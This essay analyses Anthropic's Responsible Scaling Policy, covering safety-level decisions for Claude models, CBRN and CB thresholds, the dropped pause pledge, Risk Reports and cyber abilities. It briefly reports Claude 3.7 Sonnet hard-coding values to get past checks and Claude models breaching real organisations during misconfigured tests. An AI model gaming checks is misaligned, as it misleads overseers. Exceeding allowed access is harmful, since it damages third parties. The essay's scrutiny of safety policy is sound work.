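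Obsolete's complaint that Anthropic did this "quietly" is partly right. On its policy updates page, Anthropic described its new commitment to reconsider all thresholds after each upgrade but didn't mention the commitment this replaced. Obsolete amended its article to say that a linked document discussed the change. The spokesperson also objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at will, because the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure prevents casual changes, but Anthropic can still drop a commitment.

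### The amendment eight days before launch

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the security standard that was about to apply for the first time, though Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". The standard no longer covered threats from employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

How much this matters depends on how many people have such access. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had not given a number, and that if "systems that process model weights" covers most research tools, the exclusion could apply to a large share of the technical staff. They also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against outsiders. The standard still covers criminal hackers, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them access to the weights if the employee has it.

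Two-party approval partly addresses this objection, because one dishonest or hacked employee can't obtain the weights without a second person's consent. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Its main justification is that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to mass misuse. That is reasonable for a model near the CBRN-3 threshold, but less convincing for later models, because the policy doesn't raise the required security standard above ASL-3 for a model that can replace a junior AI researcher. Rival companies and states would have strong reasons to steal such a model.

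The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard. They could be right, because the policy requires ASL-3 security, or an equivalent interim measure, as soon as the company fails to rule out the need for it. But the amendment doesn't prove a breach. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or may have reached its decision on Opus 4 after 14 May. The activation report doesn't date that decision, so outsiders can't tell. Even on the most favourable account, Anthropic relaxed the standard while already planning to release a model under it. An explanation of how many employees the change affected would have eased much of the suspicion.

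### Whether Opus 4 crossed CBRN-3

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might return to ASL-2 if not. It does not appear to have published a conclusion. The closest statement is in its explanation of the February 2026 policy, which doesn't name Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that some models had clearly approached the thresholds, but that it was substantially uncertain whether they had definitively passed them. It gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high.

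To get better evidence, Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, very probably the one by Hong and colleagues. The results suggested a gain below Anthropic's limit, but the company called them ambiguous. It also noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. By then, settling the status of Opus 4 would have had little practical value, since the company needed safeguards for the model's successors anyway.

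The later models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 kept ASL-3 protection while Anthropic focused on whether they needed ASL-4. The 2026 policy replaced CBRN-3 with CB-1, the category for help with known chemical and biological weapons. According to GovAI, that policy commits Anthropic to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. It never published a comparable positive finding for Opus 4. Because Mythos 5.1 is a much stronger model and CB-1 is a revised category, the 2026 finding can't show whether Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold in May 2025.

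## ASL-2 decisions from Claude 3 to Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic kept every Claude model before Opus 4, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at ASL-2. It justified this in three ways. Claude 3 scored below limits that Anthropic had set in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too small an advance on the last fully tested model to require another full round of tests. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 resembled models that Anthropic had already placed at ASL-2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest case. It came close to several limits, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 based on an overall judgement.

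### Claude 3: scores below low limits

The Claude 3 family, released in March 2024, consisted of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from largest to smallest. Anthropic ran its dangerous-capability tests on a version of Opus that refused less often, and applied the result to all three models. The *Claude 3 Model Card* gives an early-warning limit for each of three risks.

| Risk | Limit | Result for Claude 3 Opus |
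|---|---|---|
| Surviving and spreading without human help | Passing at least half of five tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass | Failed at least three tasks; passed a simplified version of one |
| Biological weapons | Non-experts over 25% more accurate with the model than with Google, or a 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets | Minor gain for people; no jump of that size |
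| Cyber attacks | Success in one of five attempts in at least two of six classes of expert task, with experts judging the work to be at a security researcher's level | 30% on one task, with substantial hints |

Anthropic deliberately set the limits low, which makes a score below them more reassuring. Experts had told the company that strict pass marks for misuse were hard to define, so crossing the biological limit would have led to a review by specialists, not an automatic upgrade. Anthropic also made some of the survival tasks easier, for example by supplying a machine that the model was supposed to obtain itself. This is good practice when trying to rule out a capability, because a model that fails the easier version would also fail the full one.

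The number of attempts is a weaker point. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, and Anthropic sometimes stopped before ten when the model was making no meaningful progress.

Poor elicitation was a bigger problem. On experimental questions about biological design, Opus did worse than Claude 2.1, an older and weaker model. Anthropic took this as a sign that it had failed to elicit Opus's full ability. If so, the absence of a 25% jump on those questions is weak evidence that Opus lacked the ability. The trial with people is better evidence, because users can rephrase a question until they get a useful answer. It found a minor gain in accuracy and some time saved with a model without safeguards, and no change with the ordinary model.

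Anthropic found no indicators of catastrophic risk, but added that the results "do not comprehensively rule out risk". It relied on the margin built into its limits to cover any abilities its tests had missed. That was reasonable because the model made little progress on the survival tasks and needed hints for the cyber tasks.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: too small a gain to require full testing

Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in mid-2024 and outperformed Claude 3 Opus. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, it did not reach the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have required the full set of tests. It is the clearest case where Anthropic could have relied on an earlier model's result.

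The reasoning works only if the earlier model had room to spare. If Claude 3 Opus had the sixfold buffer that version 1.0 of the policy required, a successor with less than four times its effective compute would still be below the danger level:

6 / 4 = 1.5

Without the buffer, a gain of less than fourfold could be enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic published no estimate of the actual gain, and the general benchmarks don't show how large it was. On an internal test of repairing and extending software, 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%. That is a large improvement, but it can't easily be converted into effective compute.

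Anthropic also tested the model rather than relying on the exemption alone. The tests covered its knowledge of CBRN weapons, how much it helped non-experts, and its cyber and programming skills. If the model had crossed any preset limit, the Responsible Scaling Officer, evaluation leaders and outside experts would have met to consider more testing or stronger safeguards. It was more capable than Claude 3 Opus in the risky subjects but crossed none of the limits. The UK AI Safety Institute also tested a near-final version, and METR briefly explored the model's ability to work on its own.

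The addendum omits both the limits and the scores, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the limits. Harmlessness training would have made the model refuse some questions, so Anthropic used unspecified "internal research techniques" to get answers. It conceded that the model might still have hedged and so appeared less capable than it was. Anthropic nevertheless described the model's ASL-2 classification as "indicating that it does not pose risk of catastrophic harm", a stronger claim than it had made for Claude 3, and published less evidence to support it.

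Anthropic also kept the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both released later in 2024, at ASL-2. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic said the ASL-2 standard was appropriate for all its models at the time.

### The compliance review of October 2024

Anthropic's review of the policy's first year reported four shortfalls, one of which was that its tests in one unnamed domain were not designed to establish this buffer. Anthropic explained that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It considered the risk minimal because models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might later need numerical predictions.

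This is the most important admission for the decision on 3.5 Sonnet. If the gap affected the tests of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic could not show by calculation that a successor with up to four times the effective compute was safe in that domain, and had to rely instead on the tests it ran voluntarily on 3.5 Sonnet.

Some evaluations also lacked best-of-N sampling (taking the best of several attempts) or chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it had disclosed the gaps to the decision-makers in the internal capability report. The public explanation does not report a rerun with the missing techniques, which would have tested that belief.

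Anthropic said that finishing its latest evaluations three days late had allowed better elicitation. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Careful testing matters more than punctuality, but the longer interval also gives outside techniques twice as long to improve before Anthropic must evaluate its models again. Anthropic judged the risk from all four lapses minimal and cited no outside review of that judgement.

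### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: close to several limits

By February 2025, Anthropic could no longer cite low scores on every evaluation. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes six snapshots of the model and what the company called its most rigorous assessment to date. Because the first results were complicated, the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team, which critiques its work internally, went through several rounds of argument instead of the usual single critique.

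| Test | Limit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 69.7% |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | Expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four sets | Declared saturated |
| Weapons-planning trial | Ratio of 2.8 | About 2.1 |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Removing near-duplicate lines | Success in 20% of attempts | 4 of 30 (13%) |
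| Hard software repairs | Over 50% | 23% |
| Research engineering (part of METR's RE-Bench) | Expert solution scores 1 | 0.24 |

As Anthropic acknowledged, the virology task could neither rule ASL-3 in nor out. The model also came close to the 20% limit on the task of removing duplicates, succeeding in 4 of 30 attempts when 6 would have reached it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed 4 times or fewer about a quarter of the time. However, the median score was 70.2%, and copying out the file unchanged earns about 67%, so the model achieved very little in at least half of the attempts.

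3.7 Sonnet was unreliable elsewhere too. In one attempt to speed up the training of a small language model, it made the program seven times faster, compared with the expert's fourfold speedup. It then broke its working version, hard-coded values to get past the checks, and ended with a program slower than the original.

The biological case for ASL-2 depended on how much the model could help across the whole route to a weapon. The model gave better advice on key steps than its predecessors and made fewer mistakes in critical ones. But every plan in the trial, with or without the model, contained an error that would have ruined it, and Deloitte's red-teamers also found critical errors. Some experts thought the model made too many such errors for anyone to succeed from start to finish, while others stressed how much it had improved on parts of the route. Anthropic concluded that the model's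 total help was still limited and that it remained "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds.

In the same card, Anthropic wrote that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards", and that it was speeding up work on classifiers and monitoring. The two statements are compatible because the policy required Anthropic to consider how far this model might improve through better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, not what a newly trained successor could do. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly summed up the card as showing that things looked good for now but the danger zone was approaching fast.

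Anthropic never defined "sufficiently far" as a number, but its decisions roughly indicate what it meant. In the planning trial, 3.7 Sonnet reached 75% of the 2.8 limit, which Anthropic considered far enough below it. Three months later Opus 4 reached 90%, which Anthropic considered too close. The boundary presumably lay between the two, but Deloitte had changed the marking in the meantime, so the percentages are hard to compare.

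The treatment of LAB-Bench is harder to defend. In February, Anthropic declared it saturated and "no longer" a valid test for ruling out ASL-3. In May, it brought back the same threshold and reported that Opus 4 had not reached it. Testing a stronger model doesn't make a saturated test valid again. Anthropic didn't say that the February verdict was premature, but it may have decided so, since the Claude 4 card describes even Sonnet 4, which beat 3.7 Sonnet on three of the four sets, as only nearing the human baseline.

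### Claude Sonnet 4: what the people added

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day as Opus 4 under ASL-3. Sonnet 4's virology scores were in the middle zone, and it passed the threshold on the duplicate-removal test, which 3.7 Sonnet had only approached. Anthropic based the decision mainly on two results from human testing. Sonnet 4 had a lower ratio than Opus 4 in the planning trial (1.70 against 2.53), and Deloitte's red-teamers judged it similar to 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

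The comparison with 3.7 Sonnet matters more than the one with Opus 4. If 3.7 Sonnet was correctly judged safe, a model no stronger than it should be safe too. A model weaker than Opus 4, which might be dangerous, could still be dangerous itself. But 3.7 Sonnet was already close to several limits, and Sonnet 4 may be even closer. Under Deloitte's updated marking, 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 1.53, slightly below Sonnet 4's.

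The trial used an earlier, probably weaker snapshot of Sonnet 4. Anthropic had also used an earlier snapshot in the trials of 3.7 Sonnet, but it checked that the final model's automated scores fell within the range of the snapshot's scores. Anthropic reported no such check for Sonnet 4, only a planned follow-up that it did not expect to change the outcome.

That expectation was reasonable. The control group averaged 25%, so the released model would have had to raise its users' average from 42% to 70% to reach the 2.8 limit. Even people with Opus 4, a stronger model, averaged only 63%. The final Sonnet 4 could more plausibly have come close enough to Opus 4 to fall into the same uncertain range, but that would have required a gain of about 20 points between two snapshots of one model. Deloitte's finding makes such a gain unlikely, if its staff tested a version close to the final one.

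Anthropic could have waited for the follow-up or applied ASL-3 protections to Sonnet 4 until it was done. The October card for Haiku 4.5 gives somewhat different virology scores for Sonnet 4 (0.60 and 0.58, instead of 0.55 and 0.635). The new scores are still in the middle zone, and the card reports no new trial. By then, Anthropic was using Sonnet 4 as the standard for judging another model.

### Claude Haiku 4.5: automated tests only

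Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's class of small, fast models. Because of its size, Anthropic set out to confirm that it did not need ASL-3 and relied entirely on automated tests, which it described as rapid and reproducible. It left out several kinds of evidence that it had used for Sonnet 4:

- It ran no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming, because both take a lot of resources.
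- It gave low priority to saturated tests, which it said could provide no useful information.
- It did not ask its government partners to test the model before release, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model.

Anthropic tested several snapshots, including helpful-only ones, and published the results of the one that scored highest on most tests. The released version did not differ significantly from that snapshot.

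| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| VCT (experts 0.221) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| LAB-Bench, protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| LAB-Bench, DNA sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LAB-Bench, cloning | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| LAB-Bench, figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Hard software repairs | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Cyber challenges (Cybench) | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

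Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 scored "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five biological tests for ASL-3: LAB-Bench, VCT and virology task 2. The difference is clear only on virology task 2. On LAB-Bench, Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.57 over the four sets and Sonnet 4 averaged 0.58, and the gap on VCT was 0.04. Anthropic had declared both LAB-Bench and VCT saturated in earlier cards. Saturated tests can still be used to compare two models if neither is near full marks, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 scored about the same on these two.

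Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on virology task 1, just below the 80% rule-in limit. Anthropic attributed this score mainly to the model's skill at designing genetic sequences, and argued that the skill was not robust because the model scored 0.19 for it on task 2. That is a good reason not to treat 0.76 as proof of danger, but it doesn't apply to writing laboratory protocols. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.88 for that skill on task 1, slightly above the 0.85 of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3. Haiku 4.5 also did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, another ASL-3 model, on the hardest of the five criteria for evading DNA screening, though it did not pass reliably.

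The overall score of 0.17 on task 2 is much stronger evidence, since it is far below the 50% limit for ruling a model out. Neither 3.7 Sonnet nor Sonnet 4 had produced such a result on a virology task. As an extra precaution, Anthropic also ran its automated ASL-4 tests, and Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them. The evidence supports the claim that Haiku 4.5 was roughly as capable as Sonnet 4, and in places weaker, but the results on VCT and virology task 1 don't support the statement that it was "well below" the ASL-3 thresholds in every domain.

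The larger gap is that Anthropic assumed Haiku 4.5 would help people about as much as Sonnet 4 because the two models had similar automated scores. Those scores had not been enough to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, and that decision had also needed evidence from the human trial and red-teaming. The assumption is plausible, but two models with equal test scores can differ in how well they explain a step or notice a user's mistake. Even a short red-teaming exercise would have checked it. The case for Haiku 4.5 was already indirect, since it depended on the case for Sonnet 4, which depended partly on 3.7 Sonnet and on a trial of a weaker snapshot.

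### Why size is a poor guide

Anthropic kept Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2, but shortly before, it had released the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. The previous Sonnet model, Sonnet 4, had needed only ASL-2 in May. Sonnet 4.5 had exceeded the 80% limit on both virology tasks, while the larger Opus 4 had exceeded it on only one.

Size is a fair guide to capability within one generation, when a company trains its large and small models with similar methods at about the same time, so Anthropic could reasonably extend the result for Claude 3 Opus to the smaller Claude 3 models. Size is not a reliable guide across generations, because better data and training methods let a smaller model overtake an older, larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Claude 3 Opus within a few months, while running faster and costing less, and Haiku 4.5 roughly matched Sonnet 4 within five months.

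A safety level tied to size would therefore go out of date with every generation. Anthropic avoided this by using Haiku 4.5's size to decide only how many tests to run, not which standard to apply. This is still risky because the tests it dropped for small models were the ones that had separated Sonnet 4 from Opus 4. If the next Haiku improved as much as Sonnet did between May and the autumn of 2025, automated tests alone would probably leave it in the middle zone, and Anthropic would need people to determine its safety level.

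In the 2026 cards, Anthropic compares its smaller models with its strongest ones. In June it described Claude Sonnet 5 as its most capable Sonnet model but said it did not advance the frontier set by the Opus and Mythos classes. Anthropic nevertheless rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

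## From ruling out ASL-4 to risk reports

Once Claude Opus 4 was under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that each stronger model did not need ASL-4. For weapons, this meant ruling out CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic kept ruling it out until February 2026, but with less and less confidence, and then replaced the policy that required this.

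### CBRN-4 from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6

| Model | Anthropic's wording on the distance to ASL-4 or CBRN-4 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | "well below" | Automated tests |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | "well below" | Automated tests |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | "significantly far away", but the rule-out was "less clear" than Anthropic would like | Automated tests, a trial with experts, red-teaming |
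| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | "short of", with "a substantial degree of uncertainty" | Trials with experts, red-teaming |

Anthropic sounded most confident about Opus 4.1, the model for which it had the least evidence. It ran no trials with people, did no expert red-teaming, and asked no government partner to test the model. This limited testing was defensible, because the policy required no new tests for such a small update and Anthropic had assessed Opus 4 more fully three months earlier.

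Sonnet 4.5 was harder to classify. Anthropic again relied on automated tests because the model was not "notably more capable" in the policy's sense. But it did better than Opus 4.1 on many of those tests, so the earlier work on Opus 4 was a weaker guide to what Sonnet 4.5 could do. Partly for this reason, Anthropic chose ASL-3. It still could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 had passed even the lower threshold, CBRN-3, and called the ASL-3 safeguards precautionary and provisional, as it had for Opus 4.

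Anthropic resumed testing with people for Opus 4.5, and the results were less reassuring. The experts' gain in the virology trial was just below the level set as a warning sign. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity also questioned the model for two days and found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some creative, credible ideas for enhanced biological threats. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign and planned more tests.

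Anthropic said in the introduction to the Opus 4.5 card that the CBRN-4 rule-out was less clear than it would like, but said in the chapter on weapons tests that current models were "significantly far away" from the same threshold. These statements are hard to reconcile, since it should be easy to rule out a threshold that a model is far from reaching. In the next card, Anthropic changed "significantly far away" to "short of".

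Anthropic attributed much of its uncertainty to the threat model. It did not know enough about state weapons programmes to judge what they lacked, partly because it had no access to the relevant information. More biology tests would not have fixed this. Anthropic also described CBRN-4 as raising a second-tier state programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. The policy's phrase, "substantial uplift", was vague and Anthropic had to interpret it, but this interpretation made the threshold harder to reach, because a programme could get substantial help and still be second-tier.

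For Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its earlier warnings almost word for word but still ruled out CBRN-4. Mowshowitz warned that the process was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

The consequences of failing to rule out a threshold had also changed. For Opus 4, Anthropic had to apply safeguards it had been preparing for months. For Opus 4.6, it would have had to apply ASL-4 safeguards, which nobody had fully specified. Anthropic therefore had a strong practical reason to conclude that the model fell short of the threshold. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it removes one of the reasons the Opus 4 decision was credible.

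### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the Opus 4.6 card. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped the original policy would force the company to build safeguards in time and that other developers would copy it. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded others to act, and that governments would help provide the most demanding safeguards by the time models needed them.

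Anthropic says the first two hopes largely came true. It built its classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

The other two hopes failed. Evaluation science could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so Anthropic had only weak evidence to persuade others with. Governments moved slowly, and American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

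Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

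Anthropic deserves some credit for openly changing the policy instead of quietly weakening the definitions. But it could also have kept the demanding standards and stopped when it could not meet them. Earlier versions of the policy implied that it would, and the announcement doesn't discuss this option.

### The pledge to pause

Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to press reports, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

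In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it was free to pause development even when the policy did not require it, and said this had also been true under version 3.0. Any company is free to pause, however, so the clarification doesn't replace the lost commitment. That commitment mattered because it was meant to bind Anthropic when pausing was expensive, which is most likely when competitors are close behind.

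The argument for dropping it is that a lone pause might do little good. If a rival with weaker safeguards releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the pause has delayed the harm by only a month, and the more careful company has lost its influence. This argument is strongest when the rival really is that close behind, but the company that would have to pause is also the one judging the gap, which gives it a reason to judge the gap small.

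### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and the old labels

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from a more ambitious set of safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly. One goal is to develop a largely automated way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

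The pressure a roadmap creates depends on how hard its goals are. By 2 April, less than six weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of them by launching its "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than achieving its purpose, and Anthropic sensibly replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

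The other new element is the Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's models, whereas a system card covers one. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause catastrophe and the safeguards in use, and then judge the overall risk. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous Risk Report, according to *Section 2*, a page of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal, commercial, privacy or safety reasons. METR reviewed a version of the February report that included five passages missing from the public one.

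The change affects the logic of the cards. Under the old policy, the main question was whether a model had a dangerous capability, and the answer determined the safeguards. A Risk Report instead concerns the harm that remains after the safeguards have done their work. In simplified form:

risk = chance that the model is capable × chance that someone tries × chance that the safeguards fail × size of the harm

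This approach suits cases where Anthropic can't tell whether a model has dangerous capabilities, because it can still argue that good safeguards keep the risk low. But the conclusion then depends on several estimates, and a mistake in any of them can make it wrong. A model's failure on a virology test is also easier for outsiders to understand than an overall risk rating.

Anthropic kept the ASL labels only as names for sets of protections. It released Claude Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, and the Anthropic Risk Report of that month has an appendix on "ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels". In later cards, Anthropic describes which threat models apply to a model and which protections the model has. For example, Anthropic reports that it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude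 Opus 5.

### CB-1 and CB-2

CB-1 closely follows the chemical and biological part of CBRN-3. *CB Threat Models* says the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. It also reports that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, partly because the model's specific advice could save even experts substantial time.

Anthropic was thus willing to make an admission about Mythos Preview that it had never made about Opus 4. Mythos Preview was much stronger, but the admission also required less of Anthropic, which already had ASL-3 protections in place. Anthropic has not made the same admission about every later model. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

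CB-2 took over part of the role of CBRN-4, which a model could have met in three ways: designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. CB-2 covers only the first. A model that greatly accelerated a state's work on a known weapon could therefore have crossed CBRN-4 without crossing CB-2. CB-1 is about people with much less training, so help for skilled teams with known weapons appears to fall between the two new categories, although protections designed for CB-1 may still block it.

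Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the original wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic said on its policy page the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". It called the change a clarification in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, issued two days later.

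Calling the new wording a "clarification" understates the change. Suppose a model halved the time an expert team needed to design a novel agent, but the team had to discard most of the model's suggestions. The model would significantly help the team, which would probably be enough under the old wording, but it would fall short under the new wording because it could not replace the team's best specialist.

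### The CB-2 argument beside the Opus 4 decision

Anthropic issued the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two weeks after revising CB-2. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Significant help is not enough to meet the revised CB-2, but that finding would have made it very difficult to rule out CBRN-4, which covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced states.

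Anthropic made much the same argument for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It treated both as CB-1 models, judged that their failings kept them from replacing scarce experts, and applied additional biological safeguards anyway.

The Opus 4 decision began with similar evidence but treated the doubt differently.

| | Opus 4 | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in doubt | CBRN-3 | CB-2 |
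| Cause for concern | Large gains in the planning trial and on virology tasks | Strong biological skills and, for Mythos 5, significant help to capable actors |
| Cause for reassurance | Critical errors in every plan | Weak judgement and few expert-level ideas |
| Conclusion | Not ruled out | Judged not to have crossed, with uncertainty |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 | CB-1 protections and additional biological safeguards |

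Anthropic did not accept Opus 4's errors as proof that it was below the threshold, but it did accept the failings of later models as proof. Part of this difference is justified, because CBRN-3 required only significant help, which a model can give while making mistakes. CB-2 now requires a model to replace an expert, and one missing skill can make that impossible. The rest of the difference comes from how Anthropic treats uncertain results. Under version 2.2, it had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if the result was uncertain. In the 2026 cards, it can find that a model has not crossed the threshold despite an uncertain result.

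*Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, an article from gentic.news, makes the related criticism that the system is biased towards "not crossed", because it is difficult to collect evidence strong enough to show that a model has crossed such a high threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels, which would require less evidence and so favour caution.

In effect, Anthropic answers this by applying protections for both categories whatever it finds on CB-2. This greatly reduces the practical harm of a mistaken finding. This approach has also produced something like the intermediate level that the article proposes. Anthropic places Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 below CB-2, but it gives the last two an expanded set of biological protections. Anthropic hasn't published a rule for when a model gets the expanded set. Without one, outsiders can't predict which protections the next model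 will get or tell whether Anthropic has relaxed its standards.

### Correction or retreat

Anthropic has good reasons to correct a bad threshold, even when models are close to it. It wrote the early thresholds before anyone had seen models with these abilities, and CBRN-4 turned out to depend on facts about state programmes that Anthropic could not obtain. Experts can judge much more directly whether a model could replace a leading specialist. Anthropic also published the May revision with a marked-up comparison, and it still introduced protections for both categories with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

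The argument that this was a retreat rests on the timing and direction of the changes. Anthropic narrowed its reading of CBRN-4 as the threshold became difficult to rule out, replaced it three months later, and then made CB-2 more demanding two weeks before releasing a model that it believed could significantly help capable attackers. A threshold is useful as a commitment only if a company can't move it when a model gets close. Even if each change was reasonable, the people who made it knew roughly how capable their next model was.

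Some evidence counts against the most cynical reading, which is that Anthropic revises thresholds so that it never has to declare them met. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July, but Zinner reports that it declared that threshold met in November.

The May revision's change to CB-2 looks like both a correction to the threat model and a retreat from the threshold as a commitment. Anthropic could have largely avoided the retreat by judging Mythos 5 against both the old and new wordings and publishing both results. Readers would then have known whether the model fell short because of its capabilities or because of the new wording.

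### Cyber abilities and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so it never had to decide whether to move one, but it did describe informal levels. The Opus 4.1 addendum describes the ASL-3 threat as a model that helps unskilled attackers modestly scale up known catastrophic attacks, or lets elite attackers run many more at once. At ASL-4, a model would let a state with few resources operate like one of the most advanced hacking groups. The same addendum states that Opus 4.1 remained below ASL-4 thresholds in every domain Anthropic had evaluated, including cyber.

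In August 2025, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, at least once in 30 attempts. Six months later, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the Cybench challenges Anthropic gave it, also with 30 attempts. It had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests and showed signs of abilities the company had expected to see only later. This saturation would have seriously weakened a rule-out in biology, but Anthropic had nothing to rule out in cyber. The company promised harder tests and closer monitoring.

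In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber abilities. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in cyber defence, and later announced that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. No capability threshold in the policy could have required this decision, so Anthropic's tightest restriction on a released model came from outside the policy.

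Anthropic saw a danger and responded without waiting for a rule, which can be taken as evidence that formal thresholds matter less than a company's willingness to act. But the lack of a rule also makes such a decision easy to reverse. By June, Anthropic had made Fable 5 generally available with classifiers for cyber requests, and in September it reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. Better safeguards may fully justify the wider access, but because there was no threshold, Anthropic had no published standard for how good those safeguards had to be.

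### The changed ratings of August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the risk ratings for two of the four threat models rose, though neither went above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model with its own harmful aims causes a catastrophe, rose from "very low" to "low".

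Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In July it had disclosed that Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The new rating therefore reflects lower confidence in Anthropic's earlier estimate, not the discovery of a model with harmful long-term goals.

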